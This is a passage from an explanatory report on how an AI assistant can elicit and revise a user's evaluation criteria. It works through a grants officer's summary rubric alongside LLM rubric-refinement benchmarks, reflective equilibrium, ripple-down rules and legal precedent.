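| What it doesn't cover | Findings from an independent evaluation |
| Examples | "Transformed the river", with her comment "Says who?" |

The first part limits where the criterion applies, a subject to which a later section returns.

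The method then tests the draft rubric by using it to predict the expert's comments. A model receives the rubric, a document and a passage the expert commented on, but not the comment itself. It writes the comment it expects and lists the criteria it used. Another model compares the predicted comment with the real one, scores the match from 0 to 10 and explains the score.

A third step repairs the rubric where the two comments differ. For each pair, the repair model receives the passage, both comments, the score, the explanation and the criteria used. If the expert raised a concern missing from the rubric, the model adds a criterion. If a criterion led to the wrong comment, the model can narrow it, split it or clarify when it applies. It can also merge overlapping criteria. Suppose the officer wrote "Says who?" beside "a much-loved local choir", but the comment predicted from the rubric was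 "Cut this, too long". The repair would add a criterion about sources and narrow the length criterion to exclude such phrases.

The process runs for ten rounds on the same training comments. The researchers then keep the rubric that does best on a second set of documents and report its score on a third set, which was not used to write or choose the rubric.

This is close to what TEIRESIAS did, but TEIRESIAS could use MYCIN's record of the rules that had actually produced its conclusion. Here, the repair relies on the model's own account of which criteria it used. That account may be wrong, so the repair can change a criterion that had nothing to do with the mistake.

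### Nine tasks and a small second gain

Yoshida and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the rubrics, predict the comments and score the predictions. The table gives the average score out of 10 on the third set of documents.

| Task | Who wrote the comments | No rubric | Initial rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | Human reviewer | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
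| Essays | Human reviewers | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical chats | Language model | 6.62 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Biology | Language model | 0.56 | 2.66 | 2.75 |
| Chemistry | Language model | 1.76 | 3.42 | 3.73 |
| Cybersecurity | Language model | 1.18 | 7.13 | 7.43 |
| Education | Language model | 1.37 | 3.96 | 3.95 |
| Health | Language model | 1.82 | 3.84 | 4.75 |
| Materials | Language model | 1.79 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
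| Average | | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

The initial rubric raised the average by 1.76 points, and ten rounds of repairs added only another 0.27. More than a third of that 0.27 came from the health task, and on education and materials the refined rubric did no better than the initial one. A simpler refinement, which gave the model the same information without pairing each mistake with the criteria behind it, reached 4.78. Tracing each mistake to its criterion, the most distinctive part of the method, therefore added 0.15 points.

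The first gain is also less impressive than it looks. The initial rubric added 2.2 points on average on the seven tasks where a language model wrote the comments, but only 0.4 on the two with human comments. The researchers had generated the synthetic comments from existing rubrics, so those tasks had a rubric to recover, whereas a human reviewer may not follow a fixed list. The scores for research proposals also rest on 43 comments by one reviewer on three proposals, and the scores varied so much between runs that the improvement could be noise.

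In another comparison, the model received the three past comments most relevant to each passage instead of a rubric. This approach scored 3.97 on average, below the initial rubric's 4.66, and was also slightly behind on both tasks with human comments. Writing the criteria down seems to help a model even when it could consult the comments themselves.

The repairs expanded the rubric for research proposals from five criteria to nine. The original five covered missing citations, marketing language, research questions that were too broad, theories that the student named but didn't explain, and vague methods. The four new ones covered misplaced material, unclear wording, literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and things the reviewer praised, such as well-stated limitations. Praise is easy to overlook when collecting comments, but it shows the assistant what to keep.

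In the six specialist subjects, from biology to materials, the researchers could compare the resulting rubrics with those used to generate the synthetic comments. A language model scored coverage of the original rubrics at 8.1 out of 10 before refinement and 9.2 after, while the score for avoiding unnecessary criteria fell from 8.0 to 7.8. The researchers also used the rubrics to revise poor drafts. After three rounds, the drafts met 3.4 more of the original criteria without a rubric, 4.0 more with the initial one and 4.3 more with the refined one. Here too, the initial rubric accounted for most of the gain over revising without one.

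Nobody checked the match scores against human judgement. Rubrics again helped when DeepSeek and GPT models wrote the comments on three of the tasks, so it is less likely that the gains came only from Gemini scoring its own writing higher. Gemini still did the scoring in that test, however. The method always receives the passage the expert commented on. An assistant reviewing its own draft has to find the faulty passage first, and these scores don't measure whether a rubric helps with that.

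A rubric that predicts the officer's comments may not predict her verdicts. She may write "too long" on every summary that repeats the applicant's praise. A rubric built from her comments would then penalize length and reproduce her remarks well, but she would still reject shorter summaries with the same praise. EvalGen has the opposite weakness, since its checks can match her grades without anyone knowing why. A sensible approach would be to draft the criteria from her comments and keep only those that also help predict which drafts she accepts.

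### Users who debug their own rubrics

The officer could also write the rubric herself and find its faults by using it. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this. The user names and weights her criteria and describes several levels of quality for each. GPT-4.1 then scores a piece of writing against the rubric. She can click on a score to see why the writing received it and not a higher one, or ask for a revision that would reach a chosen level. If a score looks wrong, she edits the rubric.

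In one study, six people wrote a rubric for a social media advertisement and applied it to a sample text, then did the same for a type of writing they chose themselves, such as science fiction or technical documentation. They revised and reapplied their rubrics 1.9 times on average. One noticed that the study's tool was correcting grammar under a criterion called "organisation", and rewrote the criterion to cover only structure. Another said that grading with a new rubric straight away "helps me spot flaws in my rubric".

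This kind of debugging catches a fault that rereading and discussion would probably miss, because "organisation" seems clear until someone else applies it. It also lets people correct their own criteria. But the study had no comparison group, and the rise in scores between the first and last versions (7.5 points out of 100 for the rubrics and 10.5 for the writing) doesn't show that the rubrics came closer to what their authors wanted. The last rubric might have been clearer but still left out something that mattered to its author.

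Bai and colleagues also have the tool evaluate the rubric against a "rubric-of-rubrics", which covers whether the criteria suit the task, the levels are distinct and the descriptions are clear. In an experiment, 36 people designed rubrics from scratch. The rubrics of those who used the full tool averaged 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for people who saw their rubric-of-rubrics scores without explanations and 78.4 for people who received only an overall score and a general comment. However, a language model gave the final scores using the same rubric-of-rubrics that had guided the first two groups. A second scoring method that didn't use it found a similar gap (83.1 against 77.4 and 76.8), but human experts checked the tool's scores only for essays, not for rubrics. A rubric can also have clear descriptions and distinct levels but measure the wrong things, which would show up only when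 its author judges real samples.

iRULER adds up weighted scores, so a summary that omits the amount requested can still score well if its style is excellent. In EvalGen, by contrast, an output fails if it fails any one check. The officer would never accept a summary without the amount, so she needs a strict check for that and perhaps a score for style. One EvalGen participant similarly distinguished criteria where some failure is tolerable from those that "must absolutely pass".

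Debugging a rubric is also tiring. One of the six participants said that judging the essay and the rubric at the same time "felt like my brain was splitting in two", and another disliked switching between the roles of teacher and editor. The assistant could separate the two jobs by having the officer judge a few summaries first, with the rubric's scores hidden, and then showing her only those where the scores differ from her judgments. Judging first also keeps the scores from influencing her, as it did for the radiologists described earlier.

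## What should change when a new judgement contradicts the written criteria?

Suppose the grants officer and the assistant now have a rubric. A summary must fit on one page, put the sum requested near the top, give the source of any praise, and cover the project's risks. The assistant sends her a summary of a village hall's application that meets all four criteria, and she rejects it.

The assistant could add, reword or narrow a criterion. It could also ask the user whether she wants to withdraw the verdict, or treat the verdict as a slip and change nothing. Some rejections should change the rubric, because otherwise the assistant will keep writing drafts she rejects, but changing it after every rejection will add criteria that reflect only her bad moods.

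A new criterion makes sense when the fault concerns something the rubric doesn't cover. For example, the summary might omit the work's start date. If she accepts the summary after the assistant adds only that date, and rejects other drafts without one, the rubric was missing a criterion.

Rewording is right when the rubric already covers the fault but she reads its wording differently. For example, the hall's summary may "discuss risks" in one sentence saying that prices could rise a little. If she marks each criterion separately and fails the draft on risks, the problem is the criterion's wording. Narrowing is right when a criterion works for most summaries but makes one kind worse, such as when a £200 request for a kettle has to include a paragraph on risks.

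Sometimes the verdict is wrong and the criteria should stay as they are. The officer may have misread £1,200 as £12,000, or judged the draft straight after reading five bad ones. If she can say what misled her and still agrees with the criteria, she should withdraw the verdict. The assistant shouldn't withdraw it for her, because it can't tell a mistake from a requirement she has trouble putting into words.

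That leaves rejections she can't explain. How seriously to take one depends on how mature the rubric is. Suppose she gives the wrong verdict on one draft in ten, and that early on, 30% of the drafts that pass the rubric have a real fault it doesn't cover. After one rejection, the probability of a real fault is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79.

After months of revision, perhaps only 5% of passing drafts have such a fault. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.32 that the rejected draft has one, so the rejection is more likely to be a slip. If she rejects the draft again on a fresh reading, and the two verdicts are independent, the probability rises to 0.81. An unexplained rejection in the first week is therefore a good reason to look for a missing criterion, while six months later it is a reason to ask for a second reading.

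### Adjusting rules and verdicts to each other

Philosophers have a general account of this kind of repair. In a passage from *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955) quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*, Nelson Goodman argued that rules of logic and particular inferences justify each other. We amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this justification is circular but called the circle virtuous.

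John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with judgements about cases and looks for principles that would explain and extend them. When the two conflict, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep, and she continues until they agree. The method suits the officer because nobody has an answer key for her summaries, so she can only check her verdicts against her rubric and her reasons for it, and vice versa.

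According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls counted only *considered judgements*, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also allowed people to discard judgements they had made with hesitation. Joseph Raz objected that someone trying to describe her moral sense shouldn't begin by discarding part of it. The officer's case supports Raz. Her hesitation over the first draft that discussed risks was the first sign of a requirement she later formed. It seems better to keep such judgements, mark them as hesitant and give them less weight.

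Rawls also distinguished a narrow equilibrium from a wide one. In the narrow version, the officer would look for criteria that fit the verdicts she already has and smooth out a few irregularities. In the wide version, she would also consider rival criteria, the arguments for each, and anything else relevant she knows, such as what her trustees use the summaries for. Any of this might lead her to give up a verdict.

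The philosopher Norman Daniels added that these background reasons need some support of their own. Suppose the officer justifies a new criterion by saying that trustees want to know what could stop a project. If her only evidence is that she rejected the hall's summary, she is just restating her verdict. Meeting minutes that show two trustees asking that question would be independent evidence.

### Coherent prejudice and several end points

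One objection is that the method may only make a person's prejudices consistent. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think the moral beliefs people start out confident in are credible. Suppose the officer tends to reject summaries about groups she has never heard of. The criterion "names an established partner" would fit her verdicts, and she might sincerely endorse it. Her rubric and her judgements would then agree, but she would still judge new groups less fairly.

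Defenders reply that this objection works mainly against the narrow version. In a wide equilibrium, the officer must also reconcile the criterion with the foundation's policy of funding new groups and with what she knows about bias. They add that anyone who wants to exclude bad judgements from the start needs a standard for identifying them, and reflection is supposed to supply that standard.

The reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on reflection. In a study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) found that the order and framing of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. An officer thinking hard about her rubric probably won't do better. The assistant could instead show her matching summaries, one under a well-known applicant's name and one under an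 unknown applicant's, and tell her if her verdicts differ. How much this matters depends on who is affected by the result, since a prejudice against green wallpaper is just a preference when she is choosing for her own kitchen.

The other objection is that one person can reach several equilibria. Rawls accepted that the judgements a person starts with, and the course her reflection takes, may affect the principles she settles on, but he set the problem aside. T. M. Scanlon's advice for two people who end up with different principles also works for one person. The two should trace where their reasoning diverged and ask whether either would now change that step. If both lines of reasoning still look sound, Scanlon thinks there may simply be two equally justified views.

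This problem is smaller for a rubric than in ethics. If two sets of criteria fit all the officer's verdicts and she would accept summaries written to either, she can use whichever is shorter. If they would produce different summaries next month, the assistant can settle the matter as PICK does, by showing her an example on which they disagree. The assistant still influences the outcome, because she will probably keep the first wording that seems good enough. Offering her two wordings for an important criterion would reduce that influence.

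### Better wording, new facts, a change of mind or a lower standard

The same edit to a rubric can have different causes. The officer may have found better words for what she always wanted, learned something new, changed her mind, or lowered her standard to suit what the assistant can produce. Any of these could explain the criteria drift among EvalGen's users.

To help find out why a new judgement contradicts the rubric, the officer regrades earlier drafts, mixed with new ones, without seeing their dates, her first verdicts or the rubric. The assistant changes names and figures so that she is less likely to recognise the drafts. It picks drafts that the old and new wordings of the rubric treat differently, or nearly so, because she would give the rest the same verdict whatever the reason for the contradiction.

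| What happened | Verdicts on the old drafts | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Better wording | Same as before | The new wording matches them better than the old wording did |
| New information | Different | They go back when she supposes the new fact is false |
| Changed mind | Different | They stay different a month later, and no new fact explains them |
| Lowered standard | She accepts drafts she used to reject | She rejects those drafts again once she has seen that the old standard is achievable |

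For example, the officer may stop requiring a figure for an applicant's reserves because the trustees now receive the accounts separately. If she would want the figure back once the accounts stopped arriving, she still has the same aim, which is to give the trustees the figures they need. But if she drops the assistant's recommendation from every summary because she now thinks it pressures the trustees, she has changed her mind, and the assistant should check that the new view lasts.

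A lowered standard is the easiest change to miss because the user is content. Suppose the assistant garbles the budget breakdown in ten drafts in a row and she stops asking for one. As with the EvalGen users who relaxed a rule, the test is to show her a draft that meets the old standard, in this case with a breakdown written by hand. If she merely prefers it to the summaries without a breakdown, she may have sensibly decided that she doesn't need one.

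When a user has lowered her standard because the assistant can't meet it, the old criterion should stay in the rubric, marked as suspended, with the reason. A better assistant may meet it next year, and by then she may have forgotten that she wanted it.

Users of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing assistant, changed their requests in ways that could fit more than one row of the table. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), several added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, or changed the format they had first asked for. One asked for a table comparing several vendors after the main restaurant's website had technical problems. This comparison may have been a better idea than the original request, or only the best option left. Asking whether the participant would still want it if the website worked would help settle which.

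These tests are based on argument rather than experiments with rubrics, and their results can be misleading when only a few drafts are graded. If the officer makes a mistake on one verdict in ten, two gradings of the same ten drafts will differ by chance on nearly two of them on average (10 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8), so we can conclude very little from a single changed verdict.

### A revision record, worked on five verdicts

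Once the officer thinks she knows what went wrong, she should test the repair before adopting it. A simple procedure has four steps.

1. The assistant saves the current rubric as a dated version and leaves it unedited.
2. It writes down the proposed change, the draft that prompted it, her verdict on that draft, and her reason.
3. It applies the new wording to every draft she has already judged and lists the verdicts that no longer fit.
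4. She looks only at those. For each one she rewords the change, withdraws the old verdict or gives up the change, and the assistant saves the result as the next version.

Suppose she has judged five summaries that differ mainly in what they say about risks. Version 1 of the criterion, "discusses risks", fits her first four verdicts but not her fifth, on the village hall's summary.

| Application | Risk mentioned | Her verdict | Version 1: discusses risks | Version 2: discusses a risk few projects share | Version 3: discusses a risk that could stop the project |
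|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy library | None | Reject | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Allotments | Flooding could close the site | Accept | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Choir tour | The singers may not get visas | Accept | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Boxing club | Its only coach may leave | Accept | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| Village hall | Prices may rise a little | Reject | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Fail |

She says the hall's risk could apply to anybody, so the assistant proposes version 2. This version matches her verdict on the village hall but not on the boxing club, because plenty of small charities depend on one person. She rereads the boxing club's summary and stands by her verdict, since the club would close without its coach. That gives her the idea for version 3, which fits all five cases.

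The entry in the record might read: "Version 3, 4 March. 'Discusses risks' becomes 'discusses a risk that could stop the project'. The village hall summary, rejected on 2 March, prompted the change, because trustees can't use a risk that wouldn't affect their decision. This is a better wording of an old criterion. We dropped version 2 because it gave the wrong result on the boxing club summary." A colleague who later wants to simplify the rule can see which summaries to test a shorter wording on.

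Fitting the five verdicts doesn't prove that version 3 is correct, because "discusses a risk other than cost" fits them equally well. The two wordings give different results for a summary warning that a project's main funder may pull out, so the assistant should show the officer a summary like that. The officer should also be suspicious of a rubric that fits every past verdict only because it has a special clause for each awkward case. New verdicts are a better test because nobody has tailored the rubric to them.

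The assistant also needs to be told explicitly what changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models keep up with preferences that change over many conversations. GPT-6 Astra gave the outdated answer 38% of the time when the input only implied that a preference had changed, and 24.5% of the time when an input of similar length stated the change. Its share of correct answers rose from just over a quarter to nearly half. Gemini 4 Argon also improved, but by less. Both models still gave the old answer fairly often, which is a reason to check the next few drafts after a revision.

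In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied web assistants whose instructions change while they work. Some changes added a requirement, some replaced one, and some replaced one only if a condition held, such as accepting an overnight flight if daytime flights cost over $150 more. In the steps immediately after a change, all five models behaved appropriately only 67% to 69% of the time. Rewriting the instruction without resetting the browser improved both quality and efficiency, whereas resetting the browser made results worse. By analogy, the officer's assistant should work from one up-to-date rubric rather than a chain of amendments, and should revise the existing draft rather than start again.

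### ProgSpec and the cost of undocumented changes

Software projects have kept this kind of record for decades. *RepoMAS* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the practice to a group of language-model agents working together on a task. When the work exposes a missing requirement, the system writes an "issue" that gives the type of problem, the part of the plan it affects, a description and the evidence. The system then drafts a change, which a validator accepts or sends back. Once the validator accepts a change, the agents redo only the work that depends on it.

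To test the system, Song and colleagues built ProgSpec, a benchmark of 270 tasks split equally among planning software changes, solving mathematics problems and answering questions from documents. Annotators listed 1,551 requirements in advance. Of these, 23% are explicit in the request, 31% follow directly from it or from standard knowledge, and 46% can be found only through evidence or further analysis. In one task, a user asks for old lock files to expire after a configurable time. The request doesn't give the unit or the default, but the existing code shows that the time should be in seconds and the default should be no expiry.

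A system's score is the share of requirements its final answer meets, with the three kinds of requirement weighted 1, 2 and 3. GPT-4o-mini scored 38.3 alone and 44.7 with RepoMAS. The researchers then varied what the system recorded before each change.

| Record made before a change | ProgSpec score |
|---|---|
| Full issue with evidence | 44.7 |
| Free-form note | 30.8 |
| None | 30.2 |
| Structured issue without evidence | 27.5 |
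| GPT-4o-mini alone, without RepoMAS | 38.3 |

With poor records, the revising system did worse than a single model without one. This supports noting the triggering case beside every change, though the result comes from GPT-4o-mini, which was old and weak by 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 92.1 alone and 94.5 with RepoMAS, so there was little room for careful records to improve the score. But the benefit wasn't limited to weak models, since Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 67.5 to 94.1. GPT-5.5 did all the scoring, including of its own answers.

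On the software tasks, the validator was meant to check each change against the existing requirements, yet 22.5% of the changes it accepted broke a requirement that the plan had previously met. Version 2 did the same to the boxing club. Reading a change and finding it sensible is evidently a weak check, and rerunning the earlier cases before accepting it would be a stronger one.

### ACCORD and preferences that appear or give way

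ProgSpec's missing requirements come from code, documents and calculations, while those in *ACCORD* (2026) come from a person. *ACCORD* distinguishes four ways these requirements can appear or be relaxed during a conversation. It has 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel-booking tasks, with a language model playing the customer.

A *hard* preference, which this report calls an unexpressed requirement, exists from the start, and the customer reveals it if asked. A *soft* preference is one the customer can do without, but would be less satisfied. An *unachievable* preference can't be met, so the assistant has to say so and find out what the customer would accept instead. A *triggered* preference, the benchmark's version of an unformed requirement, comes up only when the assistant mentions the feature. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates wants them after reading about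 a shoe that has them.

The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for the two strongest models on the shopping tasks, both from 2025.

| Preference | Shopping, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shopping, GPT-5.1 | Travel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Travel, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Soft | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

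Soft preferences score highest partly because an assistant that misses one still gets some credit. No model satisfied every preference in more than 30% of tasks. Another set of instructions had the models check before each step whether they were unsure what the customer wanted, and ask if they were. This didn't consistently improve results, and the weaker models asked so many questions that they often ran out of turns.

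In travel, Claude did slightly worse on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones, which contradicts the paper's claim that triggered preferences were the hardest kind for all models in both settings. The low scores on triggered preferences are also partly due to the simulated customer, which revealed the preference only 78% of the time in shopping and 75% in travel when the assistant mentioned the right feature. If Claude missed each unrevealed preference only because the customer didn't reveal it, its corrected scores would be about 0.29 in shopping, which is still very low, and 0.87 in travel, which nearly matches its score for hard preferences.

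The difference between the two settings makes sense because the travel customer chooses among about 14 options of each kind, while the shop has over a million products and Claude sent the shopper only about two messages per task. An assistant that shows people so little can't do much to help them discover what they want.

### What fixed requirements leave out

ProgSpec and ACCORD both fix the correct requirements before the assistant starts, which allows automatic scoring. Any apparent change in the requirements is therefore the assistant discovering one that was already written down. ProgSpec also excludes stylistic preferences and optional improvements, so a complaint that a summary doesn't read right cannot appear in it.

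*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that revealing fixed requirements gradually may add little difficulty. Its simulated users reveal extra demands to a coding assistant as the work proceeds. When they instead stated all of them at the start, the share of tasks in which GPT-6 Luna met both the software's requirements and the user's rose only from 19% to 20%, in a single run. The same comparison would be impossible with a real user who had to see the work before forming some of her demands, because she couldn't state them all at the start.

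Fixed requirements also hide lowered standards. In ACCORD, a shopper who wants strawberry protein powder may accept vanilla if strawberry is unavailable. The assistant then earns full marks for vanilla, which is fair because the shop has no strawberry. But the benchmark can't show whether an assistant pushes people to settle for less than they need to, because the experimenters decided beforehand what was available and what the shopper would accept instead.

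In benchmarks where users revise their requests, the latest instruction is usually the right one to follow. In DynaRev, each revision is binding once its conditions hold. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) creates retractions by adding requirements to a task and having the user remove them later, so the assistant succeeds by returning to the original goal. An assistant trained on such tasks could learn to rewrite the officer's rubric every time she misjudges a draft, and none of these benchmarks rewards it for asking her to read the draft again.

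A better experiment would follow real users for longer. Researchers could revise one group's rubrics after every contradictory verdict and the other group's only after a second reading and a rerun of earlier cases. A month later, they could compare how well each set predicts the users' verdicts on new drafts.

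## How far does an elicited criterion apply?

The assistant writes the foundation's treasurer a summary of a scout group's £200 request for a kettle, and includes a one-row budget table. The grants officer replies "leave out the budget table" and accepts the next draft.

The assistant now has a criterion but doesn't know its *scope*, the range of tasks, contexts and times it applies to. She may have meant her correction to apply only to this application, because a one-row table looks silly. She may want no table for any small grant, or none for the treasurer, who receives the full accounts separately, or none in any summary. All four readings fit her correction and differ only in what they imply for summaries she hasn't seen yet.

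| Next summary | This application only | Small grants | This reader | All summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 request, for the treasurer | Keep table | Keep table | Leave out | Leave out |
| £200 request, for the other trustees | Keep table | Leave out | Keep table | Leave out |

Each of the four readings gives a different pair of results, so her verdicts on these two summaries would distinguish them. But the verdicts wouldn't distinguish "this application only" from a fifth reading, "small grants for the treasurer", because both give the same results. A third verdict could separate those two, but she may also have meant "until the accounts stop arriving" or "for things you can buy in a shop".

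Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* that no amount of evidence removes this problem. He invented the word *grue* for things that are green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds examined after the date. Goodman answered that we trust "green" because people have used it in successful predictions. By the same reasoning, the assistant should try "small grants" before "applications from scouts" if the size of a grant has affected the officer's earlier verdicts.

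### Exceptions that stay local

Engineers who maintained expert systems in the 1980s had to decide how widely each of an expert's corrections applied. According to *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, adding a rule was easy, but the new rule invariably affected how the system handled earlier cases. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* also reports that experts who corrected an early medical system gave different justifications for a judgement depending on the context in which they were asked.

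Paul Compton and R. Jansen built a method called ripple-down rules on this observation in 1990. According to Compton's summary in *Ripple Down Rules*, they argued that experts never explain how they reach a conclusion, but justify it as correct in a particular context. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain their judgements. Compton and Jansen concluded that engineers should collect knowledge one case at a time and keep each rule in the context where it arose. Their method does this in five steps.

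1. The system starts with a default conclusion and a stored case for which it is right.
2. For each new case, it starts from the default and looks for an exception whose condition the case meets. If it finds one, it looks for exceptions to that exception, and so on. The last rule that applies gives the conclusion.
3. If the expert rejects the conclusion, the system retrieves the case stored with the rule that produced it, and lists how the new case differs.
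4. The expert picks one or more of the differences to justify a new conclusion.
5. The system makes those differences the condition of a new rule, attaches it as an exception to the old rule, and stores the new case with it.

Suppose the default is to include a budget table, and the stored case is a £30,000 river clean-up summarised for the trustees. The officer then makes three corrections.

| New case | Rule that decided | Her correction | Difference she picks | New rule |
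|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, £200, for the treasurer | Default: include | Leave out | Under £1,000 | Rule 1, an exception to the default |
| School trip, £600, two other funders, for the trustees | Rule 1: leave out | Include | Other funders pay a share | Rule 2, an exception to rule 1 |
| Roof repair, £25,000, for the treasurer | Default: include | Leave out | Reader is the treasurer | Rule 3, an exception to the default, tried if rule 1 doesn't apply |

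The kettle differed from the river clean-up in cost and in reader. The officer picked the cost, and the reader didn't come up again until the roof repair. She never had to say how far "leave out the budget table" applied in general, because she could see from each wrong summary where a rule had been applied too broadly or too narrowly.

The method protects the stored case because that case lacks the chosen feature and so can't meet the new condition. But the new rule may mishandle other cases that the old rule got right. For example, if the officer had earlier accepted a £500 summary without a table, and another funder was also paying a share of that project, rule 2 would now restore the table.

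Keeping exceptions local also leads to repetition. Suppose the next application is for £700, another funder is paying a share, and the reader is the treasurer. Rules 1 and 2 both apply, so the summary includes a table. The system tries rule 3, the treasurer's exception, only for requests of £1,000 or more, so the officer has to state the exception again under rule 2. If the treasurer later asks for tables after all, somebody has to find and change both copies.

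### Sixteen thousand small corrections

Pathologists have used this method on a large scale. In a laboratory, the system's conclusion is a comment that helps a doctor interpret test results. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes PEIRS, which St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules, all but 200 of them while the system was in daily use. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's 500 reports a day, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS because a new hospital computer system couldn't exchange cases with it.

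Pacific Knowledge Systems then sold the method to other laboratories. *RDR slides*, a presentation on the method, gives totals for seven knowledge bases at a large private practice, which used them to interpret 6,302,456 cases. Pathologists spent 353 hours adding 16,558 rules, or 77 seconds per rule and about one new rule for every 380 cases. *Industrial Applications* puts the largest single knowledge base at about 16,000 rules. Another reached 3,000 rules over eight years, and pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules to it in the first year and 10 or fewer in each later year.

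The times are short partly because they exclude most of the pathologist's thinking. By the time she opens the program to add a rule, she has already noticed the feature that makes the comment wrong and only has to select it. Compton also has a small shareholding in the company whose logs supplied the totals. Still, the method has been in routine use for decades, unlike most of the techniques in the preceding sections.

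Rules written by people who understand a subject may also carry over better to new cases. Researchers at IBM compared ripple-down rules with two statistical methods and a commercial tool for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four worked about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but the rules did much better on addresses from all of India. *Industrial Applications* suggests this was because the rules reflected an understanding of what an address should be. In this version of the method, though, the researchers wrote some of the rules without waiting for a case to go wrong.

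Laboratory data suit the method because every report lists the same kinds of measurement, so a program can work out how two cases differ. A language model could list the differences between two grant applications, but some of what matters isn't in either document. If nobody records that the kettle summary was for the treasurer, the officer can't select the intended reader as the difference. PEIRS also gave each report a single conclusion. Later systems allow several independent conclusions, so the officer would have separate rules for budget tables and for risks, with less repetition.

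### Rules that run out

The officer's correction about the kettle had several possible scopes, and she may have had one of them in mind. In other cases there is no scope to discover, because nobody has considered the situation. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this *open texture* in *Verifiability* (1945). He imagined an animal that looks like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. We use the word "cat" every day without trouble, but our use of it doesn't settle whether this animal is one.

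Waismann distinguished vagueness from open texture, which means that no definition covers every possibility in advance. "Small grant" is vague, and the officer can fix that by saying "under £1,000". The rule is then precise and gives a clear answer for every application she has seen. But if an applicant asks for £900 a year for ten years, she has to decide whether this is a £900 request or a £9,000 one. She can add a clause about repeated payments, but the next unexpected application might be for a loan.

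The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argued that lawmakers can't settle such questions beforehand because they don't know what situations will arise and their aim is not yet definite. They wanted a quiet park, but they never weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of toy cars. When the case arises, they have to choose, and the choice makes their original aim more definite.

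Hart's second reason concerns requirements that the user has not yet formed. If asked for the full scope of "leave out the budget table", the officer could give a real answer about kettles but would only be guessing about ten-year grants.

Lon Fuller objected in 1958 to an earlier version of Hart's argument by asking whether the rule about vehicles would stop local patriots from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, so Fuller thought even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. This is a good reason to store the officer's purpose with her correction. "One row tells the treasurer nothing" helps with the ten-year grant, which probably needs several rows, but "under £1,000" doesn't. A purpose can't settle every case, though, because it has open texture too.

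### How courts limit a precedent

Common-law courts have long had to work out how far a decision in one case applies to others. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to a consumer who hadn't bought the product herself. The decision could be read as a rule about opaque bottles, drinks, or manufactured goods in general. The legal scholar Julius Stone used it in 1959 to show how many rules a single precedent can support.

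Later cases narrowed the choice. In 1935 the Privy Council applied the decision to woollen underwear that had given a man a skin disease, and saw no reason to treat things people wear differently from things they swallow. If the judges had found a relevant difference, they could have *distinguished* the earlier case, which means declining to apply its rule because of that difference. The English Court of Appeal distinguished an earlier case in *Merritt v Merritt* (1970). There, a husband had promised his wife an allowance while they were on good terms, and the court had refused to enforce the promise. The Merritts had already separated when they made their agreement, so the Court of Appeal enforced it.

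Joseph Raz's *The Authority of Law* (1979) gives two conditions for distinguishing a precedent. The court must keep the old rule and add a condition to it, and the narrower rule must still justify the result of the earlier case. Ripple-down rules meet both conditions, because each exception narrows the rule above it and the stored case keeps its conclusion.

A court also has to explain why the difference matters, and later judges can reject its explanation. Ripple-down rules accept any difference, so the officer could pick "the applicant is a scout group" and the system would add it. She could choose better if the assistant asked why the difference matters and stored her answer with the case. Unlike most judges, she can also simply overrule her own earlier decisions.

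### What assistants gain by remembering

Most assistants that remember their users store notes or past messages, not a tree of exceptions. They give the model some of this stored text with each new request. The model then determines whether an old preference applies, usually without notifying the user.

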